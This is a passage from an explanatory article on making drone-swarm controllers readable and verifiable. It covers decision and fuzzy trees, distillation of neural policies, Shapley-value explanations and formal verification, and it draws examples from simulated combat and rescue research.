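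In these teams, every member had its own tree, so a reader would have to study 12 trees. Crespi and colleagues also tried giving all members the same questions, though each still learned its own actions. This left less to read, but average success fell to 27 per cent and four of the ten teams never won a battle. The shared questions may not be the only cause of the drop, because the separate trees also evolved under a scheme that spread successful ones through the team.

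One tree that the researchers print in full has 13 questions and 14 possible endings. An agent with an enemy at its lower left attacks after one question, while the usual move, up and to the left, comes after 11. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) argues against measuring readability by a tree's size, because any one decision uses only part of the tree.

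This tree also contains a dangerous rule. If there is no enemy at the lower left, and the density of allies is at least 0.5 in the agent's own area and at least 0.2 to its left, the agent attacks the square on its left without checking whether an enemy is there. Agents reached this rule so rarely in training that Crespi and colleagues regard the action as random. Tests under similar conditions would rarely reach it either, but a careful reader could find it in a few minutes.

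Named inputs can still mislead. The tree also tests for an obstacle at the upper right, and "obstacle" covers both walls and allies. A reader who thinks only of walls will misunderstand how the agent behaves near an ally.

### Fuzzy rules and fuzzy trees

Rules with sharp thresholds can make a drone behave quite differently at 4.9 and 5.1 metres. Fuzzy rules avoid this by using overlapping terms such as "near" and "medium". A membership function determines how well each term fits a measurement, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a distance d between 0 and 10 metres to the nearest teammate, a designer might choose

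near(d) = 1 − d/10 and medium(d) = d/10

At 4 metres, the teammate is then 0.6 near and 0.4 medium. Beyond 10 metres, "medium" fades out and "far" takes over. If the speed at which the two drones are approaching each other also has three terms, nine rules cover every combination:

| Distance | Approaching slowly | Approaching moderately | Approaching fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Brake gently | Brake hard | Brake hard |
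| Medium | Do not brake | Brake gently | Brake hard |
| Far | Do not brake | Do not brake | Brake gently |

One of the rules is "if the teammate is near and approaching moderately, brake hard." Suppose the teammate is 4 metres away and its approach is fully "moderate". This rule applies with strength 0.6, and the rule for a medium distance with strength 0.4. If hard braking means 3 metres per second squared and gentle braking means 1, the drone brakes at

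0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 metres per second squared

The braking changes smoothly with distance. However, several rules act at once, so someone tracing a decision has to combine them rather than find the one that applied.

A single fuzzy table needs a rule for every combination of its inputs' terms, so six inputs with three terms each require 3⁶ = 729 rules. A fuzzy tree, or cascade, splits the decision into smaller tables. One table might combine distance and approach speed into "collision risk", another battery level and distance from home into "energy margin", and a third wind and satellite reception into "navigation quality". A fourth combines collision risk with navigation quality, and a fifth combines that result with the energy margin to set the speed. If every intermediate result also has three terms, each table has nine rules and the whole tree has 5 × 9 = 45.

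A tree of smaller tables loses some detail. In the example above, "near and approaching slowly" and "medium and approaching moderately" could both produce a medium collision risk, and the later tables would then treat them the same. A perfectly trained single table would therefore do at least as well as a perfectly trained tree, but it may be far too large to train.

### The fuzzy squadron and ALPHA

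*Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch, 2015) describes a fuzzy tree that defended four simulated uncrewed combat aircraft. The aircraft followed a fixed route past missile sites and interceptors, and the controller decided when and with which defence each should respond to an incoming missile. The researchers estimated that a single table would have required a string of about 658 trillion digits. Their tree of eight tables needed 448 digits, 411 for rules and 37 for adjusting the membership functions. Artificial evolution trained all the tables together on six missions, in about 30 hours on a laptop.

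The smallest table has nine rules, which set how freely the aircraft should use their defences based on the time left in the mission and the number of known threats. The researchers added it after noticing that aircraft used their defences too sparingly and were sometimes destroyed close to the exit with plenty of missiles left. They found the fault by watching simulations, not by reading rules, but the modular design made the fix easy to add. The largest table has 192 rules, which a person could read but hardly keep in mind. Ernest and colleagues describe their controllers as easy for operators to understand, but they report no test with operators.

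The tree also helps when jamming cuts the links between aircraft. While the links work, the controller regularly assigns each aircraft one of four roles. During jamming, each aircraft follows the table for its role, so the others can estimate what it will do without hearing from it.

In 12 new missions, each run 100 times, the squadron succeeded in 91 to 100 per cent of runs, and losing even one aircraft counted as failure. The researchers had set the supply of defensive missiles in each mission to make a 90 per cent success rate achievable. The scores therefore show that the training carried over to new layouts, but they don't measure how hard the missions were. The simulation was two-dimensional, the sensors were perfect, and no other controller flew the same missions.

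*Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes ALPHA, a practice opponent for fighter pilots that applied the method in a more realistic simulation. In the paper's scenario, ALPHA flew four aircraft against two, but its aircraft had shorter-range missiles and no support from a radar plane. ALPHA used more than 150 inputs. One branch of its tree estimates a threat's effective range from its distance and the altitudes of both aircraft, then combines this with the threat's direction and turning rate to produce a "defensiveness" score from 0 to 100 per cent. Several other decisions depend on this score, so an analyst could look it up when an aircraft takes evasive action.

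Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, easily beat the controller that the Air Force's research laboratory had used before. He lost every time to a mature version of ALPHA and never scored a kill. But Lee was a co-author and had helped develop ALPHA's tactics, and the paper does not give the number of engagements and leaves formal results to later publications. The trials suggest that a fuzzy tree could be a strong opponent in a simulator, but they did not test safety. Ernest and Cohen also describe converting the rules into logic that a program can check, which is useful for proofs.

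Both systems are now mainly of historical interest because air-combat research has largely turned to neural networks. In August 2020, a network trained by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Later trials put learned controllers in a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board.

### Rules written by language models

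Language models can now write rules and code for drones. *CommandSwarm* (2026) turns natural-language commands into behaviour trees for robot swarms. In *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), an AI model wrote all the code for a drone's command and control station with little human help, and the software ran on a single real drone in flight. The researchers found this far faster than earlier human programming, but the model's context window and depth of reasoning limited what it could write.

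*Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025) describes a swarm that can obtain new code during a mission. In the demonstrations, a mixed swarm of flying and ground robots starts without code for avoiding obstacles. When the leading robot gets stuck, it sends a language model a description of itself, the swarm's organisation and the mission. The robot then extracts a new program from the reply, runs it and passes it to its neighbours.

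*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) criticises earlier language-model systems because their generated code stays fixed and cannot respond to live feedback. But fixed code has a safety advantage, because people can read and test the version that will fly. When code arrives mid-mission, the robots can be running it before anyone has read it, even if it is readable, and one mistake can spread through the whole swarm. An intermediate option is to let the language model interpret the request while conventional software controls the flight. In one choreography system that the paper describes, users specify tasks in ordinary language and a separate motion planner computes collision-free paths.

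### Does readability cost performance?

Using a readable controller sometimes reduces performance, but the loss varies with the task, and no comparison here measures it on a real drone swarm. The most thorough test used 20 small wheeled robots. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) compared Chocolate, a program that builds state machines from ready-made behaviours and conditions, with several methods that evolve neural networks. Each method designed controllers ten times for each of five missions, using the same simulator and number of simulation runs.

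In simulation, the networks did about as well as the state machines and sometimes better. On the real robots, the networks did only slightly better than random movement, while the state machines lost much less of their performance. Hasselmann and colleagues think the networks had adapted too closely to the simulator, where, for example, robots slid along walls that real ones got stuck on. Chocolate could choose only from a limited set of behaviours, so it had less opportunity to exploit such quirks. The advantage therefore came from the restricted design, which also happens to be readable. The same laboratory had developed Chocolate to cope with the gap between simulation and reality.

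More recent networks can overcome that gap. Zhou and colleagues moved their learned policy to larger quadrotors without retraining it. The quadrotors flew indoors, in the open and in woodland without satellite positioning, and had no collisions. The 2021 result is therefore a reason to test networks thoroughly, but it is not evidence that state machines always transfer better.

Some readable policies have matched black-box networks without being limited to a set of ready-made behaviours. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) trained a neural network that translates directly into logical rules, such as "turn back if the boundary is near and the drone is heading outwards, or if the battery is low." It performed about as well as competing black-box methods, but it was not tested on drone swarms. If a policy has no randomness, people can also edit its rules and put them back into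 the network.

In *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026), an ordinary neural network matched or outperformed a system with evolved rules and needed far less computation to train. The developer does this extra computation before deployment, and readable controllers can be fast once trained. ALPHA, for example, updated its plans for four aircraft every 6.5 milliseconds on one processor core.

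Comparisons between hand-written rules and learned policies are harder to interpret, because they also depend on how good the rules were. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025), a learned policy did better than a hand-written one over 500 simulated attacks by drone swarms. In Leskinen's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Surface Vehicle Hunting Missions* (2026), a simulated swarm of uncrewed boats had to find and destroy a warship, and the rule-based controller succeeded in every run while the learned one succeeded in 88 per cent. But the rule-based controller had the ship's position from the start, and the learned one failed mainly when it could not find the ship. That advantage does not explain another weakness of the learned policy, which was trained only against a stationary ship and succeeded against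 a moving one in just 5 per cent of runs.

For some tasks, a small readable policy might in principle perform as well as any other. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* cites a proof that a small decision tree can always solve a certain class of mazes optimally. The trees in that proof are "oblique", meaning that a single test can combine several inputs, such as whether 0.6x + 0.8y is less than 3. A person may struggle to see what such a test means for the drone.

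## Can a trained network be turned into readable rules?

Engineers can turn a neural network that already flies well into readable rules by training a simpler model, usually a decision tree, to imitate its decisions. This is called distillation. The tree can replace the network on the drone, in which case it should be judged by how well it flies. Or the network can stay in control while the tree describes its behavior. The tree should then be judged by its fidelity, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the network. Rudin's objection to imperfect explanations applies only to the second use, because in the first the tree is itself the controller.

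### How a program copies a policy

The simplest method is to run the network in simulation, record every observation together with the action the network chose, and fit a tree to the record. The fitting program looks for the question that best separates the actions. A common measure of how mixed a group of situations is, the Gini impurity, is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the group in which the network chose each action. Suppose the network climbed in 60 of 100 situations and held its height in the other 40. The impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. If the question "is there an obstacle within 3 metres?" puts 55 of the climbs in one group and everything else in the other, the average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to about 0.09. The program keeps the question that produces the largest drop, then splits each group again in the same way.

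A tree fitted like this has examples only of situations that the network gets into. If the network always flies down the middle of a corridor, an imperfect copy may drift a metre to the left, where the record contains nothing, and its next action may take it further off course. The program can correct this with a loop:

1. Let the tree fly in simulation and record the observations it meets.
2. Run the network on each of those observations and note the action it would have taken.
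3. Add these examples to the old ones and fit a new tree.
4. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

After a few rounds, the record also contains examples of how to get back to the middle of the corridor.

VIPER, a popular method from 2018, combines this loop with a way of choosing which examples matter most, since a small tree cannot copy everything. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, give the weight of a situation s as

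w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's estimate of the total reward from situation s if the drone keeps following the network. Q(s, a) is the estimated total if the drone first takes action a and then follows the network. The weight is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) among all possible actions. In open air, the usual action might be worth 20 points and the worst one 19.5, which gives a weight of 0.5. In front of a wall, the usual action might still be worth 20, but the worst one might lead to a crash worth −30, which gives a weight of 50. The program then picks the wall situation 100 times as often when it fits the next tree.

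Anything missing from the reward is also missing from these weights. Fan and colleagues' reward did not directly penalise the loss of a friendly aircraft, so with a reward like theirs VIPER could give little weight to mistakes that cause collisions between teammates.

The loop also requires the program to be able to run the network on any new observation. That is easy in simulation, but an engineer who has only flight logs cannot find out what the network would have done in situations the logs don't cover. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) therefore presents a method that works from a fixed record. However, such a record may contain few examples of how to recover from the simpler policy's mistakes.

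### Trees that have to work together

Milani and colleagues first applied VIPER to each member of a team separately, training each tree while networks controlled all its teammates. In the finished team, however, the teammates are also trees, which make mistakes the networks did not. The problem is worst for small trees, because each has to leave something out and two of them may leave out the same thing.

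MAVIPER, the researchers' second method, grows all the trees together and has them control the drones together when it collects new examples. It adds one level of questions to each tree in turn. Before each addition, it predicts what every teammate's finished tree would do in the recorded situations. It drops the situations in which too few of these predictions match the networks' choices, on the reasoning that one drone gains little from acting correctly if its teammates do not. It also changes the weighting by averaging over the actions that teammates might take, which favours situations in which a drone's own choice makes a difference.

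The tests used three simulated games, each lasting 25 steps. In the first, two defenders guard two targets against an adversary that does not know which target is real, and the defenders succeed if they cover both. In the second, three agents must spread out over three targets without colliding. In the third, two slow predators chase two faster prey around obstacles. Each decision tree could check at most six conditions before reaching an action.

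When a MAVIPER tree of that size replaced only one of the team's networks, the team kept more than 75 per cent of its performance in every game. Other tests replaced the whole team with trees. In the target-covering game, MAVIPER teams did significantly better than teams of separately trained trees at every tree size. In the guarding game, with trees of up to four levels of questions, separately trained defenders succeeded 33 per cent of the time against a range of opponents, and MAVIPER's defenders about 77 per cent. In the chase, MAVIPER's advantage was statistically significant in only two of six comparisons.

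Milani and colleagues then looked at which inputs the defenders' trees relied on. Both separately trained defenders used mainly the position of the real target, which left the decoy unguarded and made the real target easier to guess. The jointly trained defenders usually concentrated on different targets. A person who read only one of the separately trained trees would have found a sensible rule for guarding the right target. To see the fault, they would have to compare both trees, and a swarm of 50 drones with different trees has 1,225 pairs to compare.

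These games are much simpler than flying, and the largest team had three members. MAVIPER's filter could also be a safety problem, because it drops the situations that small trees handle badly, and some of those could be emergencies.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a tree agrees with its network in 98 per cent of situations, and a drone makes 200 decisions in a flight. If the disagreements are independent of one another, the chance of a flight without any is

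0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 per cent, and the average flight contains four. Better fidelity helps one drone more than it helps a swarm. At 99.9 per cent agreement, a single drone has an 82 per cent chance of completing its 200 decisions without a disagreement, but for a team of ten the chance is only 14 per cent.

Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent. If the network brakes when a teammate comes within 5 metres and the tree brakes at 4.8, the two will disagree at every step while a drone follows its teammate at 4.9 metres. Flights without any disagreement are then more common than they would be if disagreements were independent, but the remaining flights contain long runs of disagreements.

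The consequences of a disagreement also depend on whether the drone recovers. If it recovers immediately, only four of the 200 steps go wrong on average, but the average rises to about 152 if it never recovers from its first disagreement, because that step and all later ones count as wrong. VIPER's loop is meant to bring the average closer to four by giving the tree examples of recovery. Engineers should measure fidelity on flights controlled by the tree, because a figure of 98 per cent from the network's own flights may not hold in the places where the tree takes the drone.

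Fidelity gives every disagreement the same weight, though most may do no harm. Dispoto and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where buying or not buying usually makes little difference to profit, but a wrong choice just before a large price movement can be very costly. A drone in open sky can pass a distant tree on either side and lose perhaps a second, but choosing the wrong side at a narrow gate means a crash.

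To tell them apart, Dispoto and colleagues use the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse it is than carrying on as usual. Their method trains the simple policy both to resemble the network and to avoid actions with a large disadvantage. It rests on a limit to how much performance the copy can lose:

J_copy − J_network ≥ A − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³)

J is the expected total reward, γ is the factor that discounts later rewards, and A is the average advantage of the copy's actions in the situations the network encounters. D is the sum, over all actions, of the differences between the two policies' action probabilities, taken in the situation where that sum is largest.

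The limit is useful for training but far too loose for a safety case. Suppose γ is 0.99 and each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. If D is 0.02, the last term is 198, so the formula allows a loss greater than the network's entire reward. If the tree and the network each always pick one definite action, D is 2 as soon as they disagree in a single situation. High average fidelity therefore does not ensure a tighter limit, because D depends on the worst situation.

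### What a smaller tree loses

A tree that copies a network closely can be too large to read. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks for ten standard simulated control tasks and allowed each tree up to 1,024 endings. A tree of that size has 1,023 questions, or 2,047 nodes in total. These are some of the average scores:

| Task | Network | Tree |
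|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swim with a jointed body | 355 | 355 |
| Land a spacecraft with simple on-off engines | 149 | 233 |
| Walk on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Run with a cheetah-like body | 8,898 | 5,023 |

On the landing task, the tree did much better than the network it copied, possibly because the network had adapted too closely to its training. A tree can therefore be a good controller without accurately describing the network. The walking and running trees scored about half as much as the networks, and Ringer and Tokic suspect that even 1,024 endings were too few. Those tasks require continuous adjustment of several joints, whereas each ending of an ordinary decision tree gives one fixed action. A tree is better suited to choosing among a few manoeuvres for a drone than to controlling its motors.

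The researchers then pruned the trees. If both answers to a question lead to the same action, the program removes the question without changing the policy's behavior. Other cuts change the policy. The method that worked best in most tasks counts how often the policy reaches each node, removes the least-visited nodes, and runs the shortened tree again. If the reward has fallen too far, the program restores the nodes and tries smaller cuts. This method reduced the pole-balancing tree to six endings, and the tree still performed as well.

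Results were less consistent on harder tasks. In a version of the landing task with continuously adjustable engines, a tree with 1,024 endings earned 90 per cent of the network's score. A tree with 116 endings earned 52 per cent, but one with only 32 earned 78 per cent. Pruning may explain some of this recovery, because it can remove branches that fit accidents in the training data. Some of it could also be chance, because scores varied widely between runs.

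Pruning by visits is especially risky for drones, because emergency rules are among the least-visited parts of a controller. If an engine fails in one flight out of 1,000, 100 test flights have a 90 per cent chance of including no failure. The program could then delete the branch that handles engine failure without any loss of reward. Pruning might also remove an accidental rule like the one in Crespi and colleagues' tree, which made an agent attack without checking for an enemy. Ringer and Tokic record every accepted cut, so a reviewer can look for both kinds of deletion.

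In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) replaced the network with a set of simple formulas instead of a tree. Their program divides all possible situations into regions, each built around one example. A new situation belongs to the region with the nearest example, and the action there is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The program adds regions where, by the network's own estimates, the current formulas choose poor actions.

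In one run, three regions were enough to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. The formula for the middle region is

force = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

where x is the car's position and v its velocity. The large number in front of v means that the engine pushes in the direction in which the car is already moving, once it moves fast enough. On the final slope, the formula is simply full force to the right. Someone can check such a policy with a pencil.

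The policy for a two-legged walking robot needed about 117 regions on average and still scored only 226 points, compared with the network's 313. The walker has 24 inputs and four motors, so each region requires 100 numbers and the whole policy nearly 12,000. Each formula is simple, but a person could not keep track of them all. Adding more regions does not reliably raise the score either. When the program placed them at random, it used about 364 and scored only 195.

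Small trees also lose their value if nobody knows what the inputs mean. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distilled policies for video games into decision trees and two kinds of linear model, and the trees generally performed best. For games played from images, however, a neural network first compressed the picture into 16 numbers, and the tree's rules used those numbers. A reader can follow a rule such as "if number 7 is above 0.4, move left" but can't judge whether it is sensible without knowing what number 7 represents. A drone that steers by camera would have the same problem, but one that receives distances and speeds would not.

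Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of endings in a tree is only a stand-in for readability, which user studies would have to measure. Small trees are also useful without human readers, because a program can check every path through them. A 2026 project applies such checks to distilled drone policies.

### Explaining a network that stays in charge

If no small tree performs well enough, a developer can keep the network and explain its decisions afterwards. Armed forces have taken an interest in this approach. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) reviews explanation methods for teams of learned policies and adapts several to simulated air combat. The goal is to connect learned tactics with reasoning that people can follow, both for planning and for training military personnel. A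 related study by Selmonaj and Antonucci won a best-paper award at a NATO symposium, according to their university, SUPSI.

Feature attribution is a common kind of explanation. It divides the credit for a decision among the network's inputs, often by means of Shapley values, which come from game theory and were originally a way to share a team's winnings fairly among its players. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

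φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the network's output when only those inputs are known. The factorials make the result the average contribution of input i across every order in which someone could reveal the inputs.

Suppose a network has a 20 per cent probability of turning an aircraft away from an opponent on average, but 90 per cent in the present situation. The probability is 60 per cent if only the distance is known and 30 per cent if only the closing speed is known. Distance therefore adds 40 percentage points if it is considered first and 60 if it is considered second, an average of 50. Closing speed adds 10 points if first and 30 if second, an average of 20. The two averages add up to the 70-point difference between the present situation and the average one.

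Calculating exactly how much credit each input deserves for a decision requires considering every possible set of inputs. Fan and colleagues' network has 102 inputs, which form about 5 × 10³⁰ sets, so practical programs only estimate the credit. *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management* (2025) uses such an estimate for a network that decides when a drone should switch its radio connection, based on inputs that include signal strength, altitude and location. If location received most of the credit and signal strength almost none, an engineer might suspect that the network had memorised the simulated map.

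Attribution can also expose a policy that has stopped responding to its surroundings. In Qian and colleagues' tests on the game Ms. Pac-Man, one policy took the same action throughout the recorded games, and attribution gave almost no credit to any of its inputs.

Calculating v(S) is difficult because a network cannot run with some of its inputs missing. Filling the gaps with unrelated values can create impossible situations, such as a teammate that is 5 metres away according to one input and 500 metres away according to another. Qian and colleagues instead average the network's output over situations the policy actually visits in which the known inputs have the same values.

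This solution can wrongly credit an input that the network ignores. Suppose again that a network responds only to position, and that only the drones near the boundary have low batteries in the recorded flights. Knowing the battery level is then as good as knowing the position, so the method gives each input half of the credit. Mixing the inputs freely would correctly give the battery level none, but only by testing the network on combinations that never occurred. An investigator who reads the attribution needs to know which method produced it.

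### Credit for teammates

Actions can receive credit as well as inputs. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) adapts Shapley values to measure how one agent's action changes its teammates' decisions. In the paper's introductory example, two players have to reach the same target, and one can step on a key that unlocks a shorter path for the other. Once the path is open, the second player's choice of direction becomes more certain, and the first player receives credit.

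One measure of uncertainty the method uses is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. If a teammate is equally likely to go left or down, the entropy is 1 bit. After the lock opens and the probabilities become 90 and 10 per cent, it is 0.47 bits, so the key reduced the entropy by 0.53 bits. The method averages such changes over time and over the different orders in which agents can act. It needs only the policies, not the reward, so it can show who influences whom even when a mission has no clear score.

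In a swarm, this measure could help investigators find a drone on which many others depend. But a drone that broadcasts a false position might make its neighbours very certain about a dangerous turn, and it would still look helpful because the measure tracks certainty rather than safety. The calculation also assumes that one agent's action changes only its own state until the others act. That assumption fails when drones fly so close together that the air from one drone's propellers pushes another off course.

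None of these explanations limits what the network will do next. Qian and colleagues fill in missing inputs in a way that makes every attribution depend only on the network's outputs in situations that the policy visits. Two networks that act identically in those situations would therefore receive the same Shapley values, even if one of them would steer into a teammate when a position reading froze, which never happened in the recorded flights.

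## Can a swarm be proved safe before it flies?

Engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that a controller obeys a rule in every situation a mathematical model covers, including situations they never tested. A small readable controller is the easiest kind to verify, because a program can work through its rules exactly. A learned swarm is much harder to verify, and researchers have had to simplify it heavily, for example by letting the drones move only between the squares of a grid.

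### Turning "safe" into a formula

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the drones must always, never or eventually do. "Keep the drones apart" is too vague because it doesn't specify a distance or a time. Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system changes over time.

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain the main versions in a survey. Linear temporal logic starts from simple facts that are true or false at each moment, such as "drone 1 is inside the boundary". It joins them with words like "and", "not" and "implies", and adds symbols for time: □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and U for "until". A rescue team might write:

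- □ ¬collision (no two drones ever collide)
- □ (low battery → ◇ landed) (whenever a battery runs low, the drone lands at some later time)
- inside U recalled (the drone stays inside the area until an operator recalls it)

The last formula shows how easily a specification can go wrong. "Until" also requires the recall to happen at some point, so a drone that stayed inside the area for a whole mission but was never recalled would violate the formula. The battery formula is also too weak, because "eventually" sets no deadline.

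Signal temporal logic adds measurements and deadlines. The formula □[0, 600] (distance ≥ 2) requires two drones to stay at least 2 metres apart for the first 600 seconds. The logic also measures the safety margin. If the drones' closest approach in that time was 2.3 metres, they met the requirement with 0.3 metres to spare.

Drones that never take off satisfy every rule about collisions, so engineers combine safety properties, which rule out bad events, with liveness properties, which require good ones. Even then, the drones may satisfy both kinds of property in a useless way. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to its charging station and does so by never leaving it.

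### Checking every state

Model checking is the most direct way to test a specification against a model. A program works out every state the system can reach and every move between them. It then either confirms that the specification always holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a violation.

Suppose two drones face each other in a corridor one cell wide, and both follow the rule "move forward if the cell ahead is free." A tester starts them with two empty cells between them. Each moves forward once, finds the way blocked, and hovers. The tester has found a deadlock but no collision. If they start with one empty cell between them, however, both detect that it is free, enter it, and collide. A model checker would find this collision because it tries every starting distance.

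Proving a swarm safe is difficult because of the number of states it can be in. One drone on a grid of 20 by 20 cells has 400 possible positions. Two drones have 400² = 160,000 combinations, five have about 10 trillion, and seven have 1.6 × 10¹⁸. A program that checked a million combinations per second would take four months for five drones and about 52,000 years for seven. Speeds, batteries and messages multiply the total further. This growth is known as state explosion, and readable rules do not prevent it, because even short rules can produce a huge number of joint situations.

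### Checking a neural network

A neural network's inputs are measurements that vary continuously, so a program cannot check them one by one. It can instead use a solver to determine whether any input would make the network break a safety rule. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers do this for problems that mix logic and arithmetic. If the solver shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the network always follows the rule.

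Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, x), which are "off" when x is negative and "on" otherwise. Once the solver has fixed which units are on, the network reduces to a simple linear formula. But the hidden layers of Fan and colleagues' swarm network have 450 units, which could have up to 2⁴⁵⁰, or about 10¹³⁵, combinations of on and off.

Solvers avoid trying most of these combinations by calculating bounds and splitting the problem only where the bounds are too loose. Imagine a tiny network that turns a distance d, between 0 and 10 metres, into a turning command:

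max(0, d) − max(0, d − 2)

The engineer wants to prove that the command never exceeds 3. If the solver bounds the two parts separately, the first lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 8, so it cannot rule out a command as high as 10. It then splits the range at 2 metres. Below that distance, the second part is zero and the command equals d, which is at most 2. Above it, both units are on and the command is d − (d − 2) = 2. The command therefore stays below 3 across the whole range.

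Checking a whole flight takes much more than checking one decision, because each action changes the next observation. A verifier has to calculate everywhere the aircraft could be after one step (its reachable set), feed that entire set back into the network, and repeat, with small overestimates growing at every step.

Cameras make this harder because verification also requires a description of the images the network might receive. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained a small image generator whose variations correspond to physical conditions such as lighting. They tested their verification method on a vehicle that has to brake in an emergency. On a greyscale version with an older image generator, they either proved each starting condition safe or found a failure, whereas the best earlier method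 had left 38 per cent undecided. On a colour version that nobody had verified before, they used their own generator and decided more than 80 per cent. The results hold for real cameras only if the generator reproduces the images a real camera would produce, and they concern one vehicle rather than a team.

### Repairing a fuzzy controller

With readable rules, a solver can check the controller that will actually run. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips did this with a fuzzy tree in *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023). Ernest had earlier used the same design for ALPHA. Their controller commanded six soldiers, a medical aircraft and a tank in the video game StarCraft II. The tank's shots damage everyone near the target, including its own side, so the game is a reasonable stand-in for the problem of protecting teammates.

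The controller had 150 rules and trained on 9,000 simulated battles. In its best run, it defeated all 16 opponents and lost two soldiers. The researchers then wrote four requirements and used a model checker, JKind, to test whether the controller met them for every possible input.

| Requirement | After training | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Give a healthy soldier who is not under attack a healing priority below 0.25 | Failed: the priority could be 0.30 | Changed one rule's result from "low" to "very low" |
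| Give a nearly beaten target that already has an attacker a firing priority below 0.25 | Met | None needed |
| If a shot would hit a weakened teammate, fire only if it would do very high damage to the enemy | Failed: the firing score could be 0.55, and the tank fires above 0.50 | Lowered the results of the table that rates a shot's safety |
| Never fire if the shot would damage a teammate | Failed in the same situation | Adjusted the tables further by hand |

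After each repair, JKind proved that the requirement held. Readability made the repairs much easier. For the healing priority, the counterexample led directly to one rule, and changing one word fixed it.

The proofs are exact, but they cover only the conditions written into their formulas. The formula for the third requirement defines a "weakened" teammate as one with between 15 and 40 per cent of full health. It does not protect teammates outside that range, and in a demonstration the tank killed a soldier who was below 15 per cent without breaking the rule.

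The controller that met the strictest requirement failed its mission in the test battle. The tank held its fire as required, and the opponents killed every soldier. The model checker had examined only the controller, not how units move and take damage, so it could prove that the tank would not fire near teammates but not that the teammates would survive. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips suggest adding parts of the game to the model, which would be valuable but much harder.

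The researchers also tried replacing the tank's three small tables, which had 75 rules in total, with a single table of 625. The larger table scored slightly higher by the end of training, but they kept the smaller ones because those were easier to explain and verify. All three worked for Thales Avionics, which sells the software they used. They did not compare it with a verified neural network.

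Some of the same team had already checked a fuzzy tree for a drone. Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022) describes a simulated drone that had to use five distance sensors to fly along a corridor and visit targets. One requirement was to turn away from a wall whenever a side sensor measured less than 50 metres. The drone could navigate the corridor in many scenarios, but formal verification showed that its controller violated several of its requirements.

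### Translating a drone team for a model checker

Both fuzzy projects checked a single controller. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) is the most complete attempt to verify a learned drone team. The simulated drones have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 possible messages to teammates within 8 cells. The drones learned how to act and what the messages mean through multi-agent reinforcement learning.

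Farooq and Iqbal distilled each drone's network into a decision tree and verified the trees rather than the networks directly. A tree that used the drone's 14 raw measurements had only 78.2 per cent fidelity, so the researchers designed 50 more meaningful inputs. Spatial inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised fidelity to 89.4 per cent. Inputs about messages raised it to 94.7 per cent, and inputs about task progress raised it to 97.9 per cent.

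Each tree has about 1,800 questions, too many for a person to keep track of. The researchers suggest that auditors read only the branches that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes. The full tree is mainly for PRISM, a model-checking program that handles systems with random behaviour.

PRISM needs a finite number of states, so a translator rewrites every question in the tree to use whole numbers. "Is the target within 3.5 cells?" becomes "is the squared distance at most 12?" The two are equivalent because squared distances on a grid are always whole numbers. The result is a Markov chain, a list of states with a probability for each move between them. The probabilities reflect the starting positions and the tree's mistakes. If the network chose "left" in 94 per cent of the situations that reach a particular ending of the tree, the model moves left with probability 0.94 and otherwise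 takes another action at random.

Specifications for such a model can include probabilities. The formula

P≤0.01 [◇ collision]

means that the probability of any collision during a mission must be at most 1 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal wrote 18 specifications of this kind, covering safety, progress and cooperation.

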